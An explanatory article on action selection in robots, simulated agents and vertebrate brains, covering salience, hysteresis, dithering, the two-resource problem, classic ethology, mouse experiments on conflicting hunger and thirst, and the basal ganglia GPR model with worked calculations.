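# Action selection in robots, AI agents and the basal ganglia

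## The action selection problem, dithering and persistence

Action selection is the problem of deciding which of several possible behaviors an agent (an animal, robot or computer program) carries out at a given moment. The problem arises because different parts of the agent can prompt different behaviors at once, while the agent has only one body to carry them out. Ethologists, who study animal behavior, worked on this problem under the names "behaviour switching" and "decision-making". Robot builders encountered it later and gave it its present name.

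Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, state the problem in a way that applies to both animals and robots. It arises when two or more systems compete for the same restricted resource at the same time. In a vertebrate or a wheeled robot, that resource is usually the machinery of movement. For example, an animal's systems for detecting food and detecting predators have to use the same legs. The resource can also be cognitive, such as attention. Systems that use different resources don't conflict, which is why people can chew gum while walking.

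The same paper proposes that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, evolved to resolve such conflicts. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave later built a computational model of this idea, called the GPR model. It is the biological counterpart to the selectors engineers have designed.

Researchers use several terms loosely, so this section defines them. A controller is a part of an agent that can produce a behavior on its own; many authors call it a behavior or a module. The arbiter is the mechanism that resolves competition among controllers. A central arbiter is a separate component, like a switch wired to every controller, while a distributed arbiter consists of interactions among the controllers themselves, for instance when they inhibit one another. Gating means using a signal from outside a controller to let its output through or block it. Many arbiters are winner-take-all,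 meaning that the strongest controller gets the whole resource and the others produce no output. Blending, or command fusion, instead combines the commands of several controllers into one. A bout is an uninterrupted stretch of one behavior.

### Salience, choice and release

Discussions of action selection often merge three questions: how much support each controller has, which one controls the body, and when it has to give up control. A system can get just one of these wrong, and whichever it is, the resulting behavior may look much the same to an observer.

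The support for a controller is called its salience, a single number for how strongly the present situation favors it. Redgrave and colleagues derive salience from causal factors outside the animal (food in view) and inside it (low energy reserves), which are weighted by inheritance and learning. Saliences must be in a common currency, a scale on which different controllers can be compared. Creating that scale takes some work, because a shortage of water and a drop in body temperature have no natural unit in common.

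Jimenez-Rodriguez, Prescott and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for resolving motivational conflict via attractor dynamics*, describe one way to convert an internal quantity into a drive. They map the quantity's distance from its set point onto a range from 0 to 1, then apply an "urgency" function that produces higher drives near the physiological limit than near the set point. Without this function, an animal close to freezing might give its condition about as much weight as a moderate appetite.

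Once the conversion is in place, the arbiter can work from the numbers alone, without any information about eating or drinking. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* (2024) makes this point explicitly. But no arbiter can correct a bad scale. If a designer gives thirst half its proper weight, the agent will become dehydrated even if the competition itself is flawless.

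The winner is usually the controller with the highest salience. Redgrave and colleagues call this rule a simple and widely used heuristic, and they apply it after weighting the competitors so that some dominate others. Other rules are possible, such as a fixed ranking, which ignores small differences in salience.

Designers most easily leave open the question of release, or when a selection should end. According to Redgrave and colleagues, it should end when the act has succeeded or proved ineffective, and a competitor with more support may also interrupt it. Only interruption involves comparing controllers. Success and failure depend on the act itself, so an arbiter that receives only saliences will detect them only if they happen to change the saliences. Many simple systems have no release rule. They choose again at every step, and the controller that was just active has no advantage over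 the others.

### What a good selector has to do

The 2024 dopamine paper restates the requirements for a selector in four parts. All else being equal, the most salient competitor should win. The winner should have unrestricted use of the motor apparatus, without interference from the losers, which is called distortion. Switching should be clean, so that a competitor with a slight edge wins quickly and decisively. Finally, a winner should be able to stay active at a lower salience than it needed to win.

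These properties can be measured in that paper's robot model, where each controller has a gating signal between 0 (blocked) and 1 (fully released). A controller is fully selected at 0.95 or above, unselected below 0.05, and partially selected in between. Selection is clean when one controller is fully selected and all others are unselected, distorted when one is fully selected and another partially selected, and multiple when two or more are fully selected. The paper also defines a level of distortion, which is twice the sum of the losers' gating signals divided by the sum over all controllers. With the winner at 1.0 and one loser at 0.3, the distortion is 0.6 divided by 1.3, or about 0.46. With two fully released controllers, it is exactly 1. Distortion affects how a wheeled robot moves, because the motor commands are scaled by the gating signals and then summed, so a partly released loser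 pulls the robot off the winner's course.

A selector can switch cleanly and still persist with the winner if a slight advantage in salience is enough to decide an open contest but not to displace a controller that is already active. The selector therefore needs hysteresis, meaning that its current choice depends on the previous one. With the same saliences for eating and drinking, an agent whose selector has hysteresis keeps eating if it was eating and keeps drinking if it was drinking.

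Authors often use "hysteresis" and "persistence" as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish them. Persistence is the observable continuation of a behavior after a rival has become somewhat more salient. Hysteresis is a property of the selector that usually causes persistence. Long bouts alone are not evidence of either. An animal may keep eating simply because the first mouthfuls sharpen its appetite, so that eating remains the most salient option throughout.

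Hysteresis guards against dithering, which is switching so often between closely matched behaviors that the agent completes none of them. Redgrave and colleagues describe how it arises. As the winning behavior begins to satisfy the need behind it, its salience drops below that of a close competitor, which then takes control. The competitor's salience drops in the same way and control passes back, so dithering can occur without noise or malfunction.

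Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues model the agent's motivational state as a particle in a landscape with two wells, say one for hunger and one for thirst, separated by a barrier. The particle stays in its well until random fluctuation carries it over the barrier or the rival drive grows so strong that the well disappears. When both drives are high and equal, however, the wells can merge at the midpoint, and the agent dithers. Two equally strong needs are therefore harder to resolve than two mild ones. In one of their simulations, an agent had to leave a comfortably warm region to reach food in a colder one. It set out and turned back several times before it was hungry enough to complete the trip.

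### The two-resource problem

The standard small test of action selection is the two-resource problem, in which an agent must keep two needs satisfied at two different places. Avila-García, Cañamero and te Boekhorst (2003) used it for their robot experiments in *Analyzing the Performance of “Winner-Take-All” and “Voting-Based” Action Selection Policies* because it was already widely used, which made results comparable. A version with whole numbers is enough to show where dithering comes from and how much persistence is needed to stop it.

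The agent starts at its food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9. Each step of eating lowers hunger by 2 and raises thirst by 1, while each step of drinking lowers thirst by 2 and raises hunger by 1. Food and water are three steps apart, and both needs rise by 1 with each step of the walk. Walking to the water is part of the drinking controller's behavior, so only two controllers ever compete. Each controller's salience equals its need, and the controller with the larger need is selected at every step.

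The agent takes one bite. Hunger is now 8 and thirst 10, so it leaves for the water. Both needs rise by 3 on the way, to 11 and 13. Since they rise together, their order doesn't change and the agent never turns back halfway. One drink lowers thirst to 11 while hunger rises to 12, so the agent walks back to the food and arrives with hunger at 15 and thirst at 14. Eight steps have passed, six of them spent walking, and both needs are 5 higher than at the start. The next eight steps add another 5. The agent serves its larger need on every step, but it will still die if the needs have any fatal limit.

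The distance between food and water causes the problem. If they were side by side, the same rule would lower both needs by 1 every two steps. *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs* (Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues, 2015) makes the point more generally with a model of an animal that reduces two deficits at two locations and can reduce neither while it travels. Performing the activity with the highest motivation is provably optimal if the animal can switch instantly, but rapid alternation is no longer optimal when switching takes time.

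How long should a bout be, then? Suppose the agent always takes *k* bites, walks, takes *k* drinks and walks back. Over one cycle hunger falls by 2*k* during the meal, rises by *k* during the drinking and rises by 6 during the two walks. The net change is

2 × 3 − *k* = 6 − *k*,

and by symmetry it is the same for thirst. Single bites give the increase of 5 found above. Six bites are the break-even point, and with anything longer both needs come down from cycle to cycle.

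The agent can get there without counting bites if it switches only when the rival need leads the current one by at least some margin *m*. Each bite lowers one need by 2 and raises the other by 1, so the gap between them changes by 3. Walking does not change the gap. Once the pattern has settled, each bout begins with the need about to be served at least *m* ahead and ends with the other at least *m* ahead. The gap must therefore change by at least 2*m*, which takes at least 2*m*/3 bites. A margin of 9 makes that minimum six bites.

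Only whole bites are possible, so bouts can be slightly longer than the formula requires. Starting from needs of 10 and 9, and as long as neither reaches zero, behaviour settles into the following pattern.

| Lead required for a switch | Bites per bout | Steps per cycle | Change in each need per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bare lead) | 1 | 8 | +5 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | +3 |
| 6 | 5 | 16 | +1 |
| 8 | 6 | 18 | 0 |
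| 9 | 7 | 20 | −1 |

A margin of 8 is already enough to keep the needs level, because of the rounding, and a margin of 9 slowly reduces them. With a margin of 3 or 6, the bouts are much longer but the needs still rise, so an agent can be visibly persistent without persisting long enough to keep up with its needs.

The designer can get the same behavior by adding 9 to the salience of the active controller and letting the larger number win, with ties going to the rival. This is close to what Redgrave and colleagues recommend, a positive feedback loop that raises the support of the current winner. It also shows why the three questions are easy to confuse. A rule about release can be built into the computation of salience, and a reader who looks only at the choice rule will see only "highest number wins".

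### How much persistence is enough

The number 9 depends on the length of the walk. If the walk takes *w* steps, the break-even bout is 2*w* bites and the margin needed to secure it is 3*w*, so an agent with its water five steps away needs a margin of 15. Animals adjust in the same direction. Marshall and colleagues cite experiments, on grasshoppers and locusts among others, in which moving food sources farther apart led to longer visits and fewer switches.

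The margin can also be too large. If the agent that starts with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9 has a margin of 30, its hunger is zero and its thirst 14 after five bites, but it stays at the food for sixteen more steps, until thirst reaches 30. It arrives at the water with thirst at 33. Marshall and colleagues score their animals by the sum of the squared deficits, which penalizes one large deficit more than two moderate ones. By that measure, the agent reaches the water with a penalty of 1,098 (33² + 3²), against 281 (16² + 5²) on the corresponding first trip with a margin of 9. No choice of margin replaces the requirement to stop on success, which would have ended the meal when hunger reached zero and avoided most of the extra penalty.

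The agent also needs a rule for handling failure. If the dish is empty when the agent arrives hungry, hunger and thirst both rise by 1 with each attempted bite, so the gap between them stays the same. An agent with a margin of 9 will stand at the empty dish indefinitely. So will an agent with no margin, because hunger was the larger need on arrival and remains so. Redgrave and colleagues therefore expect the basal ganglia to receive information about whether an act is succeeding or failing, in addition to the salience of the competitors.

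Danger is the clearest case for switching at once. If escape competes on the same scale as the two needs, and an agent with hunger at 15 applies its margin of 9 to every rival, a threat must reach a salience of 24 before the agent flees. But even a relatively weak sign of a predator should interrupt a meal. Redgrave and colleagues conclude that the salience of such signs must be amplified, partly by context, until they can interrupt whatever the animal is doing. A designer can amplify them in the same way or exempt escape from the margin. Either way, a single margin for all pairs of controllers is a poor design. Housekeeping tasks such as grooming are never urgent, but they must still at some point take priority over needs that seem more pressing.

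Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2008), in *Improved Animal-Like Maintenance of Homeostatic Goals via Flexible Latching*, measured both kinds of error in simulation. Their agents gave eating and drinking equal top priority, groomed each other if neither need was active, and otherwise explored. A need became active when its energy store fell below a trigger level. To make the agents persist, a latch kept the need active until the store had risen a set amount above the trigger. A latch compares a need with its own target, whereas the margin in the two-resource problem compares it with a rival. The score was the number of useful acts over 5,000 time steps, which included eating but not walking to the food.

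Without a latch, the agents performed 886 useful acts on average, all of them eating or drinking rather than grooming or exploring. A latch of 10 units raised the total only to 903, still with no grooming or exploring, while latches of 50 and 100 units raised it to 2,824 and 3,498. Rohlfshagen and Bryson then interrupted the agents during each activity and forced them to go to a different source to continue. The agents crossed the whole world to top up stores that were nearly full, and they had less time for anything else. With the 100-unit latch, one interruption per activity cut the total to 2,627, three cut it to 1,493, and five cut it to 1,028, with almost no grooming or exploring.

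The remedy was a "flexible latch", which lets the agent reconsider after an interruption. An agent that loses its food source or grooming partner checks its store, and if the store is above an intermediate threshold, it treats the need as satisfied for the time being. For every number of interruptions tested, at least one of the four activities improved significantly over the rigid latch. The best-scoring threshold was the trigger level, although the differences among thresholds were mostly not significant. At that setting, the agent persists with an activity until it is interrupted, then resumes only if its store is low enough to have triggered the activity anyway.

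## How animals switch between conflicting motives

An engineer who gives an agent a margin or a latch knows when it will switch. Ethologists had to observe when an animal changed what it was doing and try to work out the mechanism from that.

Niko Tinbergen's *The Study of Instinct* (1951) gave the classic account, in which a hierarchy of "centers" controls behavior. His main example was the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring, hormones activate the reproductive center at the top of the hierarchy, and the fish migrates to shallow water. Once it finds a suitable territory, activation passes down to centers for fighting, nest building, courtship and care of the young. Each of these centers is blocked until the right stimulus appears, such as a rival male's red belly for fighting or a female's swollen belly for courtship. Until then, activation from above drives the fish to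 search for that stimulus. The fighting center activates lower centers for chasing, biting and threatening, which in turn control the fins and muscles.

Centers on the same level inhibit one another, so each level of the hierarchy acts as a distributed arbiter. The hierarchy also limits which behaviors compete. Biting competes with chasing but not with nest building, which belongs to another branch, so a fish that has started to fight can switch between biting and chasing without having to choose again between fighting and nest building. The model's weak point was that Tinbergen treated motivation as a kind of energy that builds up and drains away through action. Robert Hinde and other critics objected that animals often stop because of what they perceive, whether or not they have used up any such energy.

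### Displacement activities

The energy picture did offer an explanation for some odd behavior. In 1940 Tinbergen and Adriaan Kortlandt independently described what were later called displacement activities, acts that seem unrelated to the conflicting motives. Two fighting skylarks suddenly peck at the ground as if feeding. A stickleback at the edge of its territory, torn between attacking a neighbor and fleeing, digs in the sand as if starting a nest. Tinbergen proposed that attack and flight block each other, and their pent-up energy then "sparks over" into a third instinct.

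Later ethologists preferred an explanation that did not involve surplus energy. Van Iersel and Bol (1958), who studied preening in terns, proposed that the tendencies to attack and to flee each normally suppress preening. When the two are evenly matched, they also suppress each other, so they suppress preening less, and the bird preens because an ordinary cause of preening was already present. This is called disinhibition. Unlike the surplus-energy explanation, it predicts that the irrelevant act should depend on its ordinary causes. Consistent with this, Rowell (1961) found that chaffinches in a conflict groomed more if their plumage was wet or dirty.

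On this account, an arbiter built from mutual inhibition can produce a displacement activity when the two leading controllers reach a stalemate and a third, with much less support than either, takes control of the body. Displacement activities can also arise without conflict. Hungry hens pace and preen when their usual food dispenser is blocked, though no second motive is evident.

### The final common path

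David McFarland and Richard Sibly used geometry instead of a flow of energy to model motivation in *The behavioural final common path* (1975). They took the term "final common path" from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who had used it for the motor neurons through which every reflex must reach a muscle. McFarland and Sibly applied the idea to whole activities. Each activity has a tendency, which corresponds to salience, and the animal performs the activity with the strongest tendency.

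An animal's condition is then a point in a space with one axis for each internal need and one for each relevant external cue. Suppose, as one simple possibility, that the tendency to eat is hunger multiplied by the strength of the food cue. A hunger of 10 with a cue of 0.6 gives a tendency of 6, and so does a hunger of 12 with a cue of 0.5. A line through all such equivalent points is a motivational isocline. The same rule for drinking gives a boundary between the two activities, where

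hunger × food cue = thirst × water cue.

On a graph of hunger against thirst, this boundary is a straight line through the origin. Better food tilts the line, so the animal eats in some states where it would otherwise have drunk. An experimenter can find the boundary by watching at what levels of hunger and thirst an animal switches between eating and drinking, as Sibly and his colleagues did with Barbary doves. The idea of a space of needs is still in use. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a theory in which food has value to a hungry animal because it brings the animal's internal state closer to the optimum.

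The boundary alone does not explain why animals eat and drink in bouts instead of dithering across it.

### Competition or time-sharing

McFarland distinguished two ways an animal can switch from one activity to another. In competition, the tendency for the second activity rises, or the tendency for the first falls, until the second is stronger. In time-sharing, the first activity remains dominant but stops inhibiting the second for a while, then resumes. A hungry dove that pauses its meal to drink might be doing either. If it is time-sharing, hunger determines when the drinking starts and ends, and the strength of thirst matters little as long as thirst is second in priority.

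McFarland and Lloyd's *Time-shared feeding and drinking* (1973) is the early statement of the case for time-sharing. McFarland and his colleagues tested the idea by interrupting animals for varying lengths of time and observing what they did next. If a mainly hungry bird is interrupted while drinking, and hunger controls when it switches, the time allotted to drinking runs out during the interruption and the bird should go straight back to its food. If the bird was drinking because its thirst had become stronger than its hunger, it should return to the water, since an interruption does not reduce thirst. A second test was to change the strength of the supposedly subordinate motive and check whether the timing of the switches stayed the same.

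Both tests have a weakness. Unchanged timing may only mean that the change in thirst was too small to matter. The interruption test is valid only if tendencies depend solely on needs and cues, which the interruption does not change. If performing an activity temporarily strengthens the tendency to perform it, that extra strength can fade during the interruption, and a bird that switches purely by competition may also abandon its drink. This objection holds only if there is a model of competition that behaves this way.

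### Ludlow's inhibition and Houston and Sumida's feedback

A. R. Ludlow published a model in 1976 in which the current activity inhibits all others until one of them becomes strong enough to overcome the inhibition. The successful rival then becomes the inhibitor. For eating and drinking, a standard way to write such a rule is

*a*₁ = max(0, *e*₁ − *k* *a*₂)
*a*₂ = max(0, *e*₂ − *k* *a*₁),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the support for eating and drinking from needs and cues, *a*₁ and *a*₂ are what remains after inhibition, and *k* is the strength of the inhibition. If the animal is eating and not drinking, *a*₁ equals *e*₁, and drinking stays at zero until *e*₂ exceeds *k* times *e*₁. With *k* above 1 this is hysteresis. A hunger of 10 and a *k* of 1.5 mean that the animal will not drink until thirst passes 15.

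The lead required for a switch is therefore proportional to the current need. In the two-resource problem, this keeps the needs from rising forever, as they do when a fixed margin is too small. With *k* = 2, the agent that starts with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9 at first takes bouts that are too short, but as its needs rise, so does the required lead. The bouts lengthen to six bites and six drinks, the break-even length, and neither need goes above 18.

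Alasdair Houston and Brian Sumida took a different approach in *A positive feedback model for switching between two activities* (1985). The animal always performs the activity with the higher tendency, and neither activity inhibits the other. Marshall and colleagues restate the model in terms of a deficit *x* and a feedback term *f* for each activity. The tendency *v* is their sum:

*v* = *x* + *f*.

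The feedback term changes according to

d*f*/d*t* = −*β* d*x*/d*t* − *α* *f*.

The constant *β* sets the strength of the feedback, and *α* sets how fast it fades. While the animal eats, its food deficit falls at a rate *g*, so d*x*/d*t* is −*g* and the feedback on eating grows at a rate of *βg* − *αf*. At the start of a first meal, when *f* is still zero, the tendency to eat changes at a rate of (*β* − 1)*g*. If *β* is greater than 1, the first mouthfuls make the animal more inclined to eat even though it needs food less. The feedback grows more slowly as *f* approaches its ceiling of *βg*/*α*, and the falling deficit then brings the tendency down. Meanwhile, any feedback left from the last bout of drinking fades.

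The equations also give the length of the bouts. Take two activities with the same constants, no travel between them and no growth in the deficits. Once the alternation has settled, the length *T* of each bout satisfies

*αT*/2 = *β* tanh(*αT*/2),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from zero with an initial slope of 1 and levels off at 1. If *β* is 1 or less, the only solution is *T* = 0, and the animal dithers as fast as it can switch. Above 1, real bouts appear. With *α* = 1 they last about 1.1 time units for a *β* of 1.1, 3.8 for a *β* of 2 and 6.0 for a *β* of 3. The choice rule itself has no hysteresis, because the memory of what the animal has been doing sits entirely in the tendencies.

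That memory fades during an interruption. With *α* = 1, *β* = 2 and *g* = 0.2, the values in one of the illustrations by Marshall and colleagues, a drinking bout lasts 3.8 time units. If the animal is interrupted after 3, its water deficit is already 0.22 smaller than its food deficit, but drinking has 0.36 more feedback, so it would otherwise have kept drinking. This difference in feedback shrinks exponentially while the animal waits. It drops below 0.22 after about half a time unit, and an animal released later than that goes to the food. If the interruption comes in the first half of the bout, the water deficit is still larger than the food deficit, so the animal goes back to drinking however long it has waited.

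An animal whose motives only compete for control can leave its drink unfinished after a long interruption, which was supposed to be the sign of time-sharing. Houston and Sumida concluded that both their model and Ludlow's could explain the interruption data. Time-sharing may still happen, but these experiments can't establish it. The two competitive models are also hard to tell apart because they produce similar patterns of behavior.

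To find out which mechanism would serve an animal better, Marshall and colleagues added inhibition between the two tendencies to Houston and Sumida's feedback. They varied the travel time between food and water and the risk of interruption, each over a tenfold range. In every combination, the best-performing animal had inhibition that was stronger than the rate at which a tendency decays. Inhibition this strong pushes one tendency up and the other down, and reduces the number of time-consuming switches. The advantage was modest. On average, the worst settings scored a little over 12% worse than the best, and all settings in the favorable region scored within 3% of the best.

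### Mice that are hungry and thirsty at once

All these models describe tendencies that nobody had measured directly. In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) recorded brain activity in mice with two conflicting needs. They named their experiment "Buridan's assay" after the philosophers' donkey, which starves because it stands exactly between two equal attractions.

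A mouse deprived of both food and water sat with its head fixed in front of two equally close spouts, one for water and one for liquid food. One odor signaled that both rewards were available, and the mouse received a drop of about 5 microliters from whichever spout it licked first. On a third of the trials, another odor signaled that there was no reward. The experimenters salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst. Fifteen mice completed 22 sessions of hundreds of trials each, working until they were sated.

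The mice took one reward many times in a row and then abruptly switched to the other. Richman and colleagues found that this pattern matched none of three simple strategies: satisfying one need completely before turning to the other, always serving the larger need and so alternating regularly, or choosing at random. When the two needs were roughly balanced, a mouse repeated its previous choice more than 90% of the time, and the figure generally stayed above 80% even as the opposing need grew. Relative need affected how often a mouse chose water, but its last choice predicted the next one better than its needs did.

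This persistence did not save the mice any travel, since both spouts were within reach of the tongue. Freely moving mice behaved similarly in a chamber where they had to cross the middle after every reward and could have switched with little extra effort. Persistence therefore seems to be built into the mechanism rather than based on the effort each switch would take. It may have evolved where food and water were farther apart.

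The lengths of the bouts are relevant to the older dispute. They were consistent with a roughly constant chance of switching at each choice, about 6%, which implies an average run of around 16 choices. In the simplest form of time-sharing, the dominant need sets a fixed period for the other, so bouts of the subordinate activity would have a typical length. Houston and Sumida's equations also produce regular bouts unless noise is added. The number of rewards in earlier bouts did not significantly affect when the next switch came.

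To change thirst directly, the experimenters used light to activate thirst-sensing neurons for ten seconds at a time. Hungry mice sometimes switched from food to water during the stimulation. When they did, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off.

Richman and colleagues recorded from many brain regions at once in seven mice, through 1,536 channels. In the second before the odor, when the mouse could not know whether a reward was coming, about 20% of the neurons carried information about its next choice. This activity became less informative just before a switch, so it did not simply reflect the last reward. These neurons were spread across the hypothalamus, midbrain, striatum and frontal cortex.

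Their model treats this shared activity as a point that drifts over a landscape with a well for each need. Its position *z* moves according to an equation of the form

d*z*/d*t* = −*a* ∇*U*(*z*) + *b* × noise,

where *U* is the height of the landscape, ∇*U* its slope, and *a* and *b* scale the pull of the slope and the strength of the noise. Hunger and thirst deepen their wells, and each reward makes the corresponding well a little shallower. When a reward becomes available, the mouse chooses according to where the point happens to be. Needs thus shift the odds of a switch without triggering it. The simulated agent of Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues dithered on a similar landscape when both drives were high and equal. The mice showed no sign of that at balanced needs, although the 90% figure groups trials by the difference between the needs, not by how strong both were.

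With three parameters fitted to the choices, the model reproduced the distribution of bout lengths and the inconsistent effect of the stimulation. It also predicted that a mouse would be more likely to switch the longer it had to wait between choices, even if its needs stayed the same, and the mice behaved this way. A deterministic model in which only needs matter would not predict this. The recordings fitted spontaneous, noise-driven transitions better than transitions forced from outside, and no single region appeared to control the switches. This is some evidence against a central arbiter for this choice, but the probes sampled a small fraction of the brain and could have missed one.

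The balance between slope and noise determines whether such an animal behaves coherently. Too much noise makes it switch constantly, and too little leaves it stuck with one need. Small changes in the noise can have large effects. *Statistical mechanics of spontaneous behavior* (2026), a theoretical paper, uses the known result that, for weak noise, the logarithm of the average time in a well is proportional to the height of the barrier divided by the square of the noise strength. Halving the noise multiplies that logarithm by four, which turns an average stay of about 7 time units into one of about 3,000. A brain that works this way needs some way to regulate the noise or the depth of the wells, and Richman and colleagues leave open what that is. Liqun Luo, who led the work, told The Transmitter that switching back and forth lets the mice meet both needs over time without getting trapped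 in indecision.

### Hunger, thirst and inhibition in recent work

These models assume that hunger and thirst are separate quantities. In support of this, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the two needs already have distinct neural representations in young mice, before food-seeking and water-seeking mature. The representations remained distinct in adults that had spent their lives on a liquid diet combining food and water. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* trained 11 mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. Its tests provide less evidence about conflict because they deprived the mice of only food or only water at a time.

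Fruit flies provide direct evidence that one motive can inhibit another. In *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors*, activating one group of neurons made flies seek water even when they had already drunk enough, and strongly reduced feeding. This is the kind of link that Ludlow's model requires, though in one direction only. Flies also alternate between unrelated motives. *Behavior choices amongst grooming, feeding, and courting in Drosophila show contextual flexibility* describes starved flies that were covered with dust and given food. They went back and forth between eating and cleaning themselves, and spent less time on each than flies that were only starved or only dusty.

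The models must also specify how quickly an activity reduces its own motive. If thirst fell only after the body had absorbed the water, that delay alone could produce long bouts of drinking. Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2026), in *A learned oral signal drives long-lasting thirst satiation*, tested this with sham drinking, in which water passes through the mouth without rehydrating the animal. Sham drinking still quieted thirst-promoting neurons rapidly, in proportion to the amount drunk, and they stayed quiet for tens of minutes. The effect wore off with repeated sham drinking, so the animals must have learned to associate water in the mouth with later relief from thirst. Slow absorption is therefore unlikely to explain the long runs of water choices in Buridan's assay.

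## The basal ganglia as a central selector

The recordings from hungry and thirsty mice gave some evidence against a central arbiter. Redgrave and colleagues argue that the basal ganglia act as one when the competing systems lie in distant parts of the brain. They accept that much selection happens elsewhere. Circuits that generate movement patterns in invertebrates, for instance, can switch between patterns without a separate selector. But they argue that a central selector needs less wiring than mutual inhibition among all competitors, and that evolution can modify it without disturbing the perceptual and motor systems it serves.

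### Anatomy and disinhibition

The striatum, the largest of the basal ganglia, receives excitatory signals from almost the whole cortex, the thalamus and the limbic system, including the amygdala and hippocampus. The much smaller subthalamic nucleus is a second input nucleus. It excites its targets, whereas the striatum, the globus pallidus and the output nuclei inhibit theirs. The globus pallidus sends signals only to other parts of the basal ganglia. The output nuclei connect to movement centers in the brainstem and to the thalamus, which relays signals back to the cortex. In rodents the main output nucleus is the substantia nigra pars reticulata.

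The basal ganglia's output neurons fire constantly, at about 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates (Humphries, 2025, *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*). This steady firing inhibits the movement centers. When the striatum inhibits a group of output neurons, they pause, and the movement center they were inhibiting can respond to its other inputs. Neuroscientists call this release disinhibition.

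In the scheme of Redgrave and colleagues, the system that produces an action sends the command directly to the motor centers, and a side branch may carry a copy to the basal ganglia, which only gate the movement and don't compose it. The copy also has to convey the action's salience in a common currency. One candidate for this currency is the overall intensity of firing in a population of neurons, with the pattern of firing across the population specifying the action.

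Some of the evidence comes from experiments that remove the basal ganglia's inhibition of movement. Redgrave and colleagues cite studies in which a drug silenced the output neurons in rats. The animals seemed unable to resist turning toward anything that touched their whiskers, and bit it if they could. Similar treatments in monkeys produced compulsive orienting eye movements.

### The GPR model

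Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave turned the proposal into a quantitative model in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Each competing action has a channel, made up of a group of neurons in each nucleus, and the action's salience sets the channel's input. An action is selected when its channel's output falls low enough to release it.

In the output nuclei, each channel of the striatum inhibits only the output neurons of the same channel, while the subthalamic nucleus excites the output neurons of all channels. A well-supported action therefore lowers its own output and raises that of its rivals. *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain* (Humphries and Gurney, 2021) explains how the same arrangement handles switching. When a more salient action appears, the added subthalamic excitation raises the output of every channel and cancels the current selection,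 while focused inhibition from the striatum lowers the output of the new action's channel.

Each additional competitor adds to the diffuse excitation, and with enough competitors no channel could be released. The globus pallidus prevents this by inhibiting the subthalamic nucleus when the subthalamic nucleus excites it. This feedback limits the excitation as more channels become active. Gurney and colleagues call the circuit through the globus pallidus the control pathway, and the circuit that releases actions the selection pathway.

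Some striatal neurons carry mainly D1 dopamine receptors and inhibit the output nuclei directly. Others carry mainly D2 receptors and inhibit the globus pallidus. In the model, dopamine acts as a gain on cortical input, strengthening its effect on the D1 neurons and weakening it on the D2 neurons. The older account treats the D1 neurons as the start of a direct pathway that promotes movement, and the D2 neurons as the start of an indirect pathway that suppresses it.

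### The equations and a worked case

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, give the full equations. Each population in a channel has an activation *a* that moves toward its net input *u*:

d*a*/d*t* = −*k*(*a* − *u*).

It therefore settles where *a* = *u*. The population's output is zero below a threshold *θ* and equals *a* − *θ* above it, up to a maximum of 1. A negative threshold makes a population active even without input. In the equations below, *c* is the cortical input to the channel and *λ* is the dopamine level, between 0 and 1.

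| Population and its output | Net input *u* | Threshold *θ* |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum, D1 neurons (*D1*) | (1 + *λ*) *c* | 0.2 |
| Striatum, D2 neurons (*D2*) | (1 − *λ*) *c* | 0.2 |
| Subthalamic nucleus (*T*) | *c* − *P* | −0.25 |
| Globus pallidus (*P*) | 0.9 Σ*T* − *D2* | −0.2 |
| Output nuclei (*O*) | 0.9 Σ*T* − *D1* − 0.3 *P* | −0.2 |

The term Σ*T* is the sum of the subthalamic outputs over all channels, and it is all that connects one channel with another here. With five channels and no salience in any of them, every output settles at 0.169. Prescott and colleagues take this resting level as a complete block. The gate that multiplies a controller's motor command is

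gate = 1 − *O*/0.169,

with negative values counted as zero. An action is fully released when its output reaches zero.

Suppose eating has a salience of 0.6, drinking has 0.3, and three other actions have none. Dopamine is at 0.2, the level Prescott and colleagues use throughout. If we leave out the loop through the thalamus for now, *c* equals the salience. For eating, *D1* is 1.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.52 and *D2* is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28. For drinking, they are 0.16 and 0.04.

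In the subthalamic nucleus only the eating channel stays active, because inhibition from the globus pallidus outweighs the input to the others. Σ*T* is therefore the output of that one channel, 0.6 − *P* + 0.25, where *P* is 0.9 Σ*T* − 0.28 + 0.2. Substituting the second expression into the first gives 1.9 Σ*T* = 0.93, so Σ*T* is 0.489 and *P* is 0.361. The output for eating is then

0.9 × 0.489 − 0.52 − 0.3 × 0.361 + 0.2 = 0.012.

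The same steps give an output of 0.300 for drinking and 0.448 for each silent channel. Only eating's output falls below the resting level. Its gate opens to 0.93, slightly short of the 0.95 that counts as full selection. Drinking has a lower output than the silent channels because its own striatal neurons inhibit that output a little, but the basal ganglia still suppress drinking more strongly than at rest.

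This result depends on the control pathway. If the globus pallidus inhibited the subthalamic nucleus only at its resting strength, Σ*T* would be 0.945, the output for eating would settle at 0.300, and the model would release no action. With the feedback working, the saliences of the three silent channels could all rise to 0.3 without affecting the output for eating, because their subthalamic populations would stay silent. Rivals closer in salience to eating do interfere. If drinking has a salience of 0.5, the gate for eating opens only to 0.51, and with four rivals at 0.5 it opens only to 0.09.

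Repeating the original calculation at other dopamine levels shows the effect of the gain.

| Dopamine level *λ* | Output, eating | Output, drinking | Gate, eating | Gate, drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.418 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.300 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.189 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.094 | 1 | 0.44 |

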